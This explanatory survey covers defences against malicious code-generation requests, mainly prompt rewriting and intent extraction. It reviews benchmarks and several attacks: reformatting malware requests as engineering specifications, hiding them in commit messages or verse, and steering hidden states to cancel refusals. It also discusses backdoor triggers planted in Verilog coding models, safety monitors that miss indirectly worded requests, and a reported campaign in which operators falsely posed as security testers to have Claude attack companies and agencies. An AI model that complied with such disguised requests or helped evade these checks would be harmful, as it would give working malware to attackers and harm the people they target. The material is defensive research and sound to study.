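# Prompt rewriting and intent extraction as defences against harmful code-generation requests

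## What are prompt rewriting and intent extraction, and what are they meant to stop?

Prompt rewriting and intent extraction are defences for language models that write software. Both add a step between the user's request and the model. Rewriting replaces the request with a new version, usually a plainer one. Intent extraction produces a short statement of what the requested program would do, or of what the user wants it for, and passes that statement to a model or a safety check. These defences are meant to stop users from getting malware by disguising the request. A model may refuse a plain request for malware but write the same program when the user changes the tone, claims a role or formats the request as a technical document.

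A coding model turns a description in ordinary language, or a piece of unfinished code, into a program. Early models completed a few lines in an editor. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes current ones as able to work alone for hours or even days. A code agent is a coding model with tools for running its own code and acting on the results.

Developers train these models to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for users of its coding agent Codex, gives stealing credentials as an example of what the model should refuse. Developers also run safety classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor traffic to and from the model for misuse. OpenAI routes traffic flagged as high-risk to a less capable model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, blocks some categories of request outright, and when a classifier flags a possible attempt to generate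 malware, it can add instructions that steer the model's reply. A jailbreak gets past these safeguards by prompting the model in an unusual way.

### Four layers of one request

Suppose a user says they are a compliance engineer and urgently need a script that watches a folder and uploads every new file to a server. This request is harmless and has four layers.

The functional specification is the part of a request that determines what the program must do, such as watch a folder for new files and send them to a given address. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical way to identify it, devised for code that describes computer chips. A component belongs to the specification if changing it would change the tests that the finished code has to pass. Replacing "new files" with "deleted files" would change the tests, but removing "urgently" would not.

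Urgency is one of many style cues, which are features of tone that don't change the requested function. *Say It Differently* (2025) rewrites harmful instructions in eleven styles, including polite, flattering, fearful and threatening, with the aim of keeping their meaning the same.

The compliance engineer is part of the framing, which is the role, story, claimed authority or document format in which the user sets the request. *SpecCloak* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding models with another kind of framing, a specification-style layout. Framing is harder to dismiss than tone because it would matter if it were true. A real compliance engineer may well have permission to copy those files, but anyone can claim to be one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* therefore checks such claims outside the prompt. Individuals show a government identity document, organisations supply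 a registration number, and a company's in-house attack-testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

The remaining layer is the purpose, what the user wants the program for. The user in the example never states one. The word "compliance" in the framing suggests that the copies are for an auditor, but nothing in the specification confirms this.

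That gap matters because a backup tool and a data thief's program can both fit this specification exactly. Both watch a folder and upload what appears in it. Anthropic lists general IT and cloud administration among benign uses, but prohibits transferring stolen data from its owner's devices to devices outside that owner's control, including through well-known cloud providers. The difference depends on who owns the files, who controls the server, and whether the owner agreed, none of which need appear in the code. Such a request is called dual-use because the program it asks for can serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

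Removing the framing and style cues therefore affects requests differently. When the specification itself shows the harm, as with a program that encrypts a stranger's files and demands payment, a plain restatement makes the harm easier to see. In the stolen-folder case, the harm lies only in the purpose, so an accurate restatement of the function reads like a request for a backup tool and may omit the one odd detail that would have made a reviewer look more closely. Defences that restate function are best suited to requests like the ransom program. Requests like the stolen-folder one require evidence about purpose or authority, which the user may not have supplied.

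### What a system does with an extraction

The extractor is the model that performs the extraction. For the example, it might return "a program that uploads each new file in a folder to a remote server".

A defence can replace the request with that sentence. The coding model then never receives the urgency or the job title, so neither can affect its output. It also doesn't receive anything else the extractor left out, such as which file types to skip.

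The extracted sentence can instead go to a request check, which judges safety before any code is written. In SpecReveal, which Chen and colleagues propose alongside their attack, an auxiliary model restates in plain language what the requested program would do, and a detector then judges both the original request and the restatement. If the detector passes them, the coding model still works from the user's own words, so a poor extraction can produce a wrong verdict but doesn't change the request the coding model receives.

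The third use is comparison. Yang and colleagues run the coding model on both the full request and the extracted function, and compare the two sets of probabilities for the next piece of code. A large difference suggests that something other than the function is influencing the output, so the system gives more weight to the extracted version.

These defences occupy different places in one pipeline, which runs in this order:

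| Stage | What happens there | Defences that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user submits text, code or both | Identity checks completed in advance |
| Extractor | A model states the function or the purpose | Rewriting, which sends the statement on in place of the request |
| Request check | A detector judges the request, the statement or both | Safety classifiers; SpecReveal |
| Coding model | The model refuses or writes a program | Refusal training; the side-by-side comparison of Yang and colleagues |
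| Code check | A reviewer, scanner or test run examines the program | Antivirus scans; runs in an isolated environment |

Few systems have every stage. Those that check the code may compare it with the extractor's statement of what the program should do, in which case a mistake made at the second stage carries through to the last.

### A malicious user, or a poisoned model

This literature covers two different threats. In one, a malicious user wants a sound model to write malware, knows that the model would refuse a plain request, and looks for wording that avoids the refusal.

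In the other case, the user is innocent and an attacker has tampered with the model's training. Yang and colleagues study this for Verilog, a language engineers use to describe circuits. The attacker adds altered examples, typically 1% to 5% of the training data, so that the model writes sabotaged code whenever a certain word or phrase appears. This trigger can be an ordinary word describing quality that an honest engineer might type. A software patch can't remove the sabotage once a factory has built the design into a chip.

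Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker who poisons a model will tend to hide the trigger in words with no functional role, since a trigger that altered the function would risk failing the tests. An extractor that keeps only the function then drops the trigger, and the user gets clean code. But when the user is malicious, the harm is usually in the function itself, so an accurate extraction has to preserve it, and the defence succeeds only if a model or a check then recognises the harm and refuses. Good results against poisoned models are therefore weak evidence that extraction works against malicious users, who can also study the defence and reword the specification itself.

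### How researchers measure success

Most of the evidence on malicious users comes from fixed collections of harmful requests, and two of them recur throughout this field.

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 473 prompts built from malicious code in public GitHub repositories. Of these, 282 request code from a description. Among those 282 prompts, 80 name the malware with an explicit keyword, 102 describe its function without such a keyword, and 100 wrap a keyword-free description in a jailbreak text. The other 191 prompts supply malicious code and request that the model complete it (100) or translate it into another programming language (91). The average refusal rate across eleven models was 28.71%.

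RedCode-Gen is the smaller of the two parts of *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for code agents. It has 160 prompts, twenty in each of eight categories such as adware, ransomware and rootkits. Each prompt gives the first line of a Python function and its docstring (a plain-language description of what the function does), and the model has to write the rest. The docstrings describe the malicious parts in detail, so the harm is explicit in the prompt. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, still uses these tasks, giving them to teams with separate members for design, coding, review and testing.

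Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the harmful result, and it depends heavily on what a study counts as success. The loosest measure counts every response that isn't a refusal, which can include gibberish and harmless programs that don't do what the attacker asked.

A stricter method is to have another language model, the judge, read and label each response. In RMCBench the judge was GPT-4, which sorted responses into refusals, harmful compliance and unclear cases. The refusal rate is the share labelled as refusals. Chen and colleagues checked 269 of GPT-4's 5,203 labels by hand and found 96.2% accuracy by their weighted measure. But the errors were concentrated among responses labelled harmful, where 27 of the 195 checked were actually unclear, often meaningless fragments of malicious code. The benchmark's refusal rates are therefore more trustworthy than its counts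 of harmful output.

Guo and colleagues scored RedCode-Gen with a GPT-4 judge, a compiler and VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. As the coding model, GPT-4 refused 13.8% of the tasks and reached 65.0% accuracy by the judge's scores, but antivirus products flagged only 4.4% of its output. Guo and colleagues took the low figure as a sign that the models' malware was much less malicious than human-written malware. Scanners may also miss new code that resembles no known sample, so the figure is weak evidence of either harm or harmlessness.

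The most demanding measure is to run the program in a sandbox, an environment isolated from real systems. RedCode's scripts for checking what a program did are part of RedCode-Exec, the half of the benchmark that tests whether agents will run risky code. The SpecCloak study by Chen and colleagues added a sandbox test for the other half, RedCode-Gen. The study counted a program as a success only if it ran to completion and behaved as expected for its malware family, such as by writing encrypted copies of a user's files.

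In their tests of OpenAI's o4-mini on the 160 tasks reworded as engineering specifications, the attack's success rate was 67% or 33%, depending on the measure. The model refused 46 tasks, a judge counted 107 as successful attacks, and execution confirmed 53. The lower rate is better evidence that the model produced working malware, but it can understate the danger. The sandbox had no outside network access and stopped each program after twenty seconds, so it could miss malware that waits or needs a remote server. A program that fails on a small bug may also be very useful to an attacker who can fix it.

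Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious coding requests, including RMCBench and RedCode. They report that in JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test of jailbreaks against code agents, agents starting from an empty workspace accepted 61% of attacks on average, and 27% ran end to end.

Their main conclusion is that refusal rates from different collections are not comparable. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and share no common list of malware categories. Some contain plain requests, some use jailbreak texts, and others spread the request over several turns of conversation. A model could therefore refuse 80% of the prompts in each of two collections but be refusing different kinds of request. None of the thirteen reports a statistic for how far independent labellers agreed on what counts as a refusal.

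At least two collections offer human labels for calibrating an automatic judge, although Young and Moody say that none does. RMCBench includes a small hand check, and Young and Moody's own entry for a collection named MalwareBench describes 300 responses labelled by experts. Their narrower complaint is still valid, and it applies directly to rewriting and extraction. A defence that raises the refusal rate by a few points on one collection, as scored by one judge, may have changed little. Comparisons between defences are most informative when they use the same tasks, the same coding model and the same definition of success.

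RMCBench and RedCode-Gen also contain only harmful requests, so a defence that blocked every message would get a perfect score on both. Measuring the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks or flags, requires a second set of prompts that are harmless but preferably resemble the attacks. In the SpecCloak study, Chen and colleagues matched 100 attack prompts with 100 harmless programming requests from the same eight categories. Within these categories, ordinary network administration looks a lot like a trojan.

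## How much does the wording of a coding request change whether a model refuses?

Changing the wording can take a model from refusing nearly every request to refusing almost none. The clearest evidence comes from small open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), which refused most malware requests in plain English but almost none of the same requests written as engineering documents. The effect varies much more among large commercial models, and a model that doesn't refuse may still fail to produce working malware.

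### Risk words and document format

In the SpecCloak study, Chen and colleagues took 104 tasks from RedCode-Gen, thirteen from each of its eight malware categories, and wrote each one in four ways. Two versions were in ordinary English and two followed the layout of an engineering specification. Within each pair, one version kept explicit risk words, such as the name of a type of malware, and the other left them out. They gave every version to five models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model refused.

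| Model | Plain English, risk words kept | Plain English, risk words removed | Specification, risk words kept | Specification, risk words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100 | 66.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.2 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.0 | 41.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 | 54.8 | 8.7 | 6.7 |

Removing the risk words from a plain request cut refusals by 33 to 62.5 percentage points. Rewriting the request as a specification while keeping those words cut them by 73 to 100 points. If the models had been refusing mainly because of the words, they would have refused these specifications about as often as the plain requests. Removing the words from a specification changed the refusal rate by at most two points, since the models already refused hardly any specifications.

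It is less clear which part of the specification template was responsible. Besides changing the layout, the template adds a professional role, details of how to build the program and an instruction to return only code. It also tends to give harmful operations neutral names, so a version that keeps the word for a type of malware may still describe the malware's behaviour less plainly. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the template as one package and leave open how much each part contributed.

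### What changes inside the models

Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes a prompt. To measure whether a model was about to write code, they took 128 harmless programming tasks and asked each model to implement, copy, explain or review a function. They defined a "code-output" direction as the average difference between the hidden states for the implement and copy prompts and those for the explain and review prompts. The further a prompt's hidden state lies along this direction, the more the prompt resembles a request to write code.

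Harmful requests in specification form lay further along the direction than their plain-English counterparts in all five models, with or without risk words. In a follow-up test on 16 other harmless tasks, telling the model to return only code raised alignment with the direction by 0.17 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect alignment. Switching the layout from prose to a list of fields changed it by at most 0.025. The specification template also tells the model to return only code, so that instruction may account for much of the shift and the document format for little of it.

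Chen and colleagues next altered the models' hidden states directly. They computed the average difference in hidden states between plain requests with risk words and specifications without them, then added it while the models processed plain requests on tasks held back for testing. Every request that a model had previously refused now got a response other than a refusal, and between 71% and 100% of those responses looked like code.

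Random changes of the same size, used as a control, had uneven effects. They overturned none of Llama 2's 64 refusals but 42 of Qwen3's 63. On Llama 3, eight random directions overturned between 0 and 53 of 58 refusals, depending on the direction. Refusal in some of these models is evidently easy to disrupt, although random changes often produced gibberish. On Qwen3, 38 of 64 outputs were degenerate under random changes, while the direction taken from the specifications produced code every time.

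These tests show that specification prompts and a shift towards code output occur together, and that a related but different change to the hidden states can stop a refusal. They don't show that the shift towards code output stops refusals when a user sends a specification. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis that causal mediation "remains unestablished", but in their conclusion they say they have "proposed and validated" a gating mechanism, in which the engineering format switches on a code-writing mode that prevents recognised harm from leading to a refusal. The more cautious statement fits the evidence better. To support the stronger one, they would need to cancel only the code-output shift during a real specification prompt and find that the refusals returned.

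### How much of the output is working malware

A near-zero refusal rate can overstate an attacker's success, because many of the responses may be useless. Mistral refused none of the 104 specifications without risk words, but an automatic labelling system classed only 47 of its responses as carrying out the request. It classed 53 as degenerate and four as partial.

The full SpecCloak attack automates the rewording. A model drafts a specification-style request and then, in a second role, criticises the draft. After at most three rounds, the attack sends the result to the target model once. Chen and colleagues ran it on the 160 RedCode-Gen tasks against eight models, including commercial ones, for 1,280 attempts. The targets refused 132 attempts, and sandbox tests confirmed working malicious behaviour in 370 (28.9% of all attempts).

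The other 778 attempts, about three in five, ended in neither a refusal nor confirmed malware. These could include buggy programs, code that left out the malicious part, and real malware whose behaviour the sandbox's restrictions blocked.

Fewer refusals did not mean more working malware. GPT-5.6-terra refused one request and produced 27 confirmed programs, while o4-mini refused 46 and produced 53. Removing the specification template and the rounds of criticism from the attack reduced o4-mini's refusals to 28, but also reduced its working programs to 11. Refusal counts alone would therefore make the weaker attack look more dangerous than the full one.

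In the same comparison, removing only the specification template reduced the confirmed successes on two larger models, from 83 to 58 on Qwen3-Coder-Plus and from 53 to 32 on o4-mini. The template increased successes on all four models tested, but each still had well over half as many without it.

### Other ways of disguising the aim

An attacker can also leave the description of the malware readable and move it to another part of the prompt. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Ouyang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with CodeJailbreaker, an attack that puts the description in a commit message, the short note in which a programmer explains a change to a codebase. The instruction to the model is harmless and asks it to make the change that the note describes.

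Ouyang and colleagues compared this with direct requests on seven models, using 182 prompts from RMCBench. The average attack success rate (roughly the share of responses that don't refuse) rose from 49.4% to 79.1%. Under a stricter measure, which required the code to match the malicious description, it rose from 42.6% to 64.8%. The attack success rate on GPT-4 rose from 36.3% to 80.8%. A well-known style of jailbreak text lowered GPT-4's rate to 23.1%, so disguising a request elaborately can make it less likely to succeed than asking directly.

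The disguise made far less difference when the prompt already contained most of a malicious program. On 64 tasks that asked the model to fill a gap in existing code, the success rate was 96.2% for direct requests and 98.2% with the commit message. Because direct requests almost always succeeded, a defence that only strips disguises from such prompts would have little effect.

*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares a wider range of disguises. Its benchmark, MalwareBench, applies eleven jailbreak methods to each of 320 hand-written requests for malware, making 3,520 prompts. Across the 29 models tested, the abstract reports that the average refusal rate falls from 60.93% for the plain requests to 39.92% for the jailbreak versions.

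Their detailed results point to a smaller fall. The average refusal rate under attack, 49.65%, covers all 29 models, but the results for plain requests cover only twelve, with an average of 61.1%. For those twelve, the average under attack works out at about 53.5%, or 48.8% if only GPT-4o's labels count. The fall is therefore around 8 to 12 points, not the 21 the abstract implies. The choice of judge changed the refusal rate more than the attacks did. GPT-4o-mini counted 63.2% of the same responses as refusals, while Llama 3.3 counted 40.7%.

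Refusal rates also varied widely among the eleven methods behind the average. Models refused 73% of requests written in a cipher, a higher rate than for plain requests, though the plain figure covers fewer models. The most effective method replaced the most malicious words with harmless ones, and models refused 31.9% of the reworded requests. That is slightly below the range Chen and colleagues found for plain English without risk words.

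Some of this success may come from changing what is requested. In one example from Li and colleagues, the original request is for a script that sends a network's traffic to malicious websites, and the rewording changes these to "different websites". An administrator might need that script for routine work. The new wording no longer contains the harm, so a model that writes the script hasn't necessarily missed a harmful request. Experiments on wording need to check that the meaning is unchanged, because an automatic rewriter can easily alter it.

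The twelve models also refused plain requests more often when they described the malware in detail (66.7%) than when they described it roughly (47.5%), so technical detail doesn't lower refusals by itself. In plain English, detail seems to make the harm easier to recognise, whereas the specifications in the SpecCloak study were also detailed but were almost never refused.

### Verse, and the gap between providers

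Poetry is a useful test of how far the effect of wording reaches because it is an unusual way to ask for a program. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent them to 25 models from nine providers. On average, 62% of the responses were unsafe. The six poems about cyberattacks were among the most successful, drawing unsafe responses 68% to 84% of the time.

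The study has no results for prose versions of the hand-written poems, so its larger part is better evidence. There, a language model turned 1,200 harmful prompts from a general safety benchmark into verse, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 8.1% to 43.1%. Most of these prompts have nothing to do with code.

The overall figure averages over large differences between providers. For DeepSeek's models, the unsafe share of responses rose from 9.9% for prose to 72.0% for verse, and for Google's from 8.9% to 65.8%. For OpenAI's it rose from 1.8% to 8.7%, and for Anthropic's from 2.1% to 5.2%. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave slightly fewer unsafe responses to verse than to prose, so the word "universal" in the paper's title is too strong. These models date from 2025, and their providers have since released newer ones. Still, the differences show that sensitivity to wording isn't a fixed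 property of language models, and that some developers had already reduced it greatly.

In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which feature of a poem makes a model more likely to respond unsafely. They studied one model, Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe responses to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the poems. In 30 matched pairs, they removed features such as rhyme and metre from the poems one at a time and added them to the prose. Each feature changed the outcome in only about 16% of cases.

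Adding rhyme to the prose turned seven of the 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in all seven, the rhyme had required replacing a harmful word with a softer synonym. Putting harmful words back into the poems and removing them from the prose changed the outcomes consistently. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the poems succeed because they build up unusual style and lose the words that safety training has taught the model to refuse.

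A simple classifier using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word influences the next one, could tell verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. It could predict whether a response would be unsafe with only about 66% accuracy. The model's attention clearly differs between verse and prose, but that difference has little connection with whether the model refuses.

A weakness of the study is that its poems may differ from the prose in what they request as well as in style. The model that converted the prose to verse was instructed to mask the original request and to make the poem ask for practical guidance. On a separate set of 20 matched pairs, Qwen3-14B gave seven unsafe responses to the poems and six to the prose.

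Vocabulary seems to matter more for the poems than for the specifications, where models still complied when risk words were left in, possibly because a specification, unlike a poem, gives an alarming word an innocent professional setting. The two studies also used different models and kinds of request, and neither tried the other's format. The disagreement may not matter much for a defence that restates requests, since a good plain restatement would restore the harmful vocabulary and remove the unusual form.

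### Safety monitors miss the same requests

Many systems place a separate request check in front of the model. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether this check catches what the model misses, using 647 harmful requests from general benchmarks. Each request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, and language models and human annotators checked that all three asked for the same thing.

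Gemma-4-31B, the main model in the study, answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once in eight tries, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The model refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both found a harmful answer when they judged it against the original request, so in most cases the softer wording had not just made the request milder.

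Four request checks flagged indirect requests less often than blunt ones. Karne set each check to flag 1% of ordinary, harmless prompts. At that setting, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests but only 15% of the indirect ones, and WildGuard flagged 99% and 54%. Of the 344 requests that the model answered only when they were worded more softly, the best check missed 153 and the worst missed 321. Combining two checks barely helped when the pair was held to the same 1% limit on false alarms, because the checks tended to miss the same requests.

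Karne also altered the hidden states of one check, Qwen3Guard, without changing the text, by adding the average difference between its hidden states for indirect and blunt wording. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the answered indirect requests, up from 26%. With a difference computed only from harmless requests, it flagged 96%. The check was evidently treating bluntness itself as a sign of danger.

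Karne reduced the problem by training Qwen3Guard further on harmful requests in all three wordings. The check then caught 98% of the indirect requests that the model would answer, up from 24%, but it also began to flag 16% of harmless indirect requests. Adding harmless examples in all three wordings brought that down to 1.1%, while the check still caught 89% of the harmful ones. The retrained check also flagged 9% of harmless questions containing a violent word, such as how to kill a Python process, up from 0.4% before retraining.

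These requests weren't specific to code, and the experiments on training covered only two checks. Still, the checks did well on blunt wording, which suggests why a blunt restatement, such as the one SpecReveal produces, could be valuable. The remaining difficulty is in the extraction, because the extractor has to detect the harm in an indirect request before it can state it bluntly.

### A false claim of authority in a real attack

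Attackers have used framing in real attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which people supplied the targets and an automated framework had Claude investigate several of them at once. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse. But the operators claimed that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using Claude for defensive testing. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, and Anthropic detected it only later, because of the sustained activity.

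This case shows that claiming a false role can work in practice, but not how often it works or how Claude would have responded to the same instructions without the claim. As in the stolen-folder example, even a perfect description of the technical steps would not show whether the systems' owners had given permission.

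## What happens when the request is rewritten before the model sees it?

Rewriting tends to reduce the success rate of disguised requests to about that of plain ones. It therefore helps mainly when the model already refuses plain harmful requests. The main risk is that the rewriter weakens the request while simplifying it, so that the model fulfils a milder version of something it should have refused.

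Rewriting the request takes one extra model call. The system first sends the user's message to a second model, the rewriter, with an instruction such as "restate this in neutral language". The coding model sees only the rewriter's output, and either refuses or writes code.

### The paraphrase defences of 2023

The idea of rewriting requests as a defence came from image recognition, where defenders had used generative models to redraw suspect pictures and remove any hidden tampering. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried the same with text. They tested it against an attack that added a string of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) to a harmful request. An optimisation program had searched for strings that stopped models from refusing, and the results usually looked like gibberish. They had ChatGPT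 paraphrase each request, expecting it to keep the request's meaning but fail to reproduce the string.

Paraphrasing the request cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no adversarial string attached. On Guanaco, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, against 31% for plain requests. On Alpaca, it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca complied with 95% of plain harmful requests. That small drop occurred because the paraphraser sometimes detected the harm and returned a refusal instead of a paraphrase.

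One request was for a script to take over a self-driving car and crash it. The paraphrase stated the same aim in other words, and the model refused. On Vicuna, paraphrasing never turned a failed attack into a successful one. But these requests were already blunt, so the paraphraser had little to interpret and few chances to make them milder.

The defence lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. The paraphrases were also limited to 100 tokens, which is too short for many requests that include existing code. Jain and colleagues suggested paraphrasing only prompts that a detector had already flagged.

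They also showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphraser could defeat it. Their optimiser found an input that made a Llama 2 paraphraser output a chosen adversarial string word for word. They expected this to be harder against a paraphraser whose parameters and instructions the attacker can't see.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) extended the paraphrasing defence to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the model reads. Researchers have also tried paraphrasing against poisoned models. Some later defences paraphrase a prompt several times and combine the responses.

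Another approach keeps the user's words but adds punctuation between them. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) use an evolutionary search to choose where to insert the marks. Across 33 models and 22 types of attack, the most common harmfulness score fell from 10 out of 10 to 2, while the average score for answers to harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. Those questions were short and conversational, and added punctuation could do more damage to a request containing code, where a bracket can change what a program does. Reš and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

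### Neutralising the style

A paraphraser can drop a meaningless string from a request without making any judgement. But a faithful paraphrase may well preserve a frightened tone, because the tone is expressed in ordinary language, so the rewriter needs instructions on what to discard.

*Say It Differently* tests such a rewriter. The study used 512 harmful prompts, 156 each from MultiJail and JailbreakHub and 200 from HarmBench. Each prompt was put into eleven styles, both by pasting it into a fixed template for the style and by having GPT-4.1 reword it. Sixteen models answered, ranging from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o mini and Grok 4. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each response was ethical.

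GPT-4.1 also rewrote the styled requests. It was given a list of the eleven styles and instructed to write a short, neutral version with the same meaning. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The styled column uses GPT-4.1's rewordings, which on average worked better than the templates. The averages are means across the sixteen models.

| Dataset | Models | Original | Styled | Neutralised |
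|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5 | 63.0 | 14.0 |
| HarmBench | Average of sixteen | 10.4 | 36.1 | 11.0 |
| MultiJail | Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6 | 35.9 | 9.5 |
| MultiJail | Average of sixteen | 4.9 | 28.8 | 7.6 |
| JailbreakHub | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.6 | 73.1 | 14.6 |
| JailbreakHub | Average of sixteen | 32.1 | 48.7 | 5.7 |

On HarmBench, the neutral versions succeeded about as often as the originals. On MultiJail, they succeeded slightly more often for twelve of the sixteen models. One would expect both results from a rewriter that removes most of the added style but doesn't change the request.

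This explanation doesn't fit JailbreakHub, where the neutral versions succeeded less often than the originals on all sixteen models, usually by a wide margin. Nobody had added a style to the originals, so the rewriter must have removed something else. JailbreakHub draws on jailbreak prompts collected from real use, and many probably contain jailbreak framing that an instruction to be brief would cut. The rewriter may also have cut part of the harmful request itself, in which case the model was answering an easier question.

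The paper presents drops below the original rate as evidence that style, rather than paraphrasing in general, causes the jailbreaks. The JailbreakHub results suggest the opposite. The study can't settle the question because it has no second rewriter that shortens each prompt but keeps its tone, and no check that the neutral versions still ask for the same thing.

The study may also overstate the benefit of neutralising prompts. On HarmBench, no single style had a success rate above 13.8% averaged across the models, yet the average in the styled column is 36.1%. The column therefore probably counts a prompt as successful if any of its eleven styled versions worked, which gives the attacker eleven attempts against one for the original. Individually, curious and fearful wording raised the HarmBench rate from 10.4% to 13.8% and 13.2%, while angry, scolding and threatening wording lowered it to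 below 5%. One change of tone thus has a modest effect on average, and much of the danger comes from an attacker who can keep trying. The study doesn't specify how many attempts the neutralised prompts got. If each got only one, some of the improvement comes from having fewer attempts.

Rewriting can also remove a request's style but leave its framing in place. The rewriter's instructions include an example in which an anxious user cites an invented medical condition to justify wanting an offensive reply. The sample rewrite drops the anxiety but keeps the condition, and adds an explanation of how the condition makes insults seem friendly. A rewriter that follows this example could make a false excuse more convincing.

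The study tested no harmless requests, so it reports no false-positive rate and doesn't show how often a neutral version loses something the user needed. Its datasets aren't specific to code and cover subjects such as violence and misinformation as well as cybercrime. Shortening a programming request is particularly risky because these requests often depend on small conditions. In the folder-upload example, a short neutral version might omit which file types to skip, and the resulting program would run without errors but upload the wrong files.

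### Cutting out only the adversarial part

A more selective rewriter would leave harmless requests untouched and, in suspicious ones, change only the words responsible for the attack. Fang and Fang (2026) propose such a system, Adversarial Prompt Disentanglement, in *Disentangling Adversarial Prompts*.

The system first turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A neural network compresses these lists and is meant to put benign and adversarial content in separate parts of the result. In parallel, the system builds a graph that links tokens with similar meanings and measures how easily the graph would split in two. A small classifier uses both results to label the prompt benign or adversarial. If the prompt is labelled adversarial, the system removes or rephrases the malicious part and sends the revised prompt to the model.

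In tests on three datasets, the classifier was right 92.3% of the time and flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. Fang and Fang report that the system reduced harmful outputs by 87.4% and took about 12 milliseconds per prompt. On 300 code-injection prompts of a kind absent from its training data, detection was slightly lower, at 88.7%.

These figures mostly measure detection. The paper describes the cutting step in one sentence and doesn't test it separately, so the fall in harmful outputs could have come from deleting nearly the whole prompt. It doesn't name the model that the system protected. According to the abstract, the effect on performance is negligible, but the results don't measure how well the model answered after an edit.

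The derivation also has a gap. It assumes that one part of the compressed version holds the adversarial content and another the benign content. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and statistical independence between the parts, but nothing in it assigns the adversarial content to one of them. The paper also doesn't explain how the system uses the compressed numbers to identify which words to delete.

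Even a perfect rewriter would work better against some attacks than others. It could separate a jailbreak text from the request that follows it. But a request for ransomware has no independent harmless part, because searching for files, encrypting them and displaying a message are harmful in combination. If the rewriter deleted the demand for payment, the request would still be for a program that encrypts someone's files, and a coding model might well write it.

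### Softened requests

That deletion is an example of softening, in which a rewriter turns a harmful request into a milder one. Softening is most dangerous when it changes how the program is described but not what it does. If a user wants to record a colleague's typing in secret, and the rewriter asks for "a program that records keystrokes", it has disguised the request as an attacker would. The coding model no longer sees the secrecy or the colleague, but the user still gets a working tool for spying. A rewriter could also change the function, for example by asking for a program that counts the user's own keystrokes, which would be safer but isn't what the user asked for.

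Wang, Wan and Wang (2026), in *SRD-GUARD*, try to prevent softening by rewriting each request into five more direct versions. The rewriter is instructed not to add new aims or weaken harmful ones. Four small models score the original and every rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four scores for each version. It blocks the request if any version reaches 6, and passes the original on unchanged if every version stays below 3. In all other cases, it adds a warning. If the rewrites score higher on average than the original, the system sends the riskiest rewrite, because the model is more likely to recognise and refuse a harmful request in that form. Otherwise, it sends the original.

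The full system stopped 91.4% of attacks using three kinds of jailbreak on a Llama 3 model without safety training, and 100% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without the rewriting step, these figures fell to 50.7% and 64.5%. With the defence in place, the two models refused 8% and 12% of 300 harmless requests chosen because they sound sensitive, about two percentage points more than without it.

In one test on the Llama model, 24% of harmless requests were refused with a single rewrite, against 8% with five. The choice of scoring models mattered even more. Adding a fifth scorer cut the defence's success from 85% to 66% and raised refusals of harmless requests to 32%, so the good results may depend on this particular set of models. The tests also counted only refusals. A programmer with a borderline but honest request may get an answer to its most suspicious version, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure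 how well such answers meet the original need.

A coding agent can also soften a request without a separate rewriter. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SKILLSHIELD* that it never should. Their defence adds a document of security rules, compiled from known attacks or recorded failures, to the agent's standing instructions. Under a fixed preamble, the agent must refuse a harmful request entirely and must not rewrite it into a "safe" version. They argue that an agent that swaps a malicious web address for a harmless one, or runs only the safe steps, still shows the user how the attack works and produces code that the user can easily redirect to the real target.

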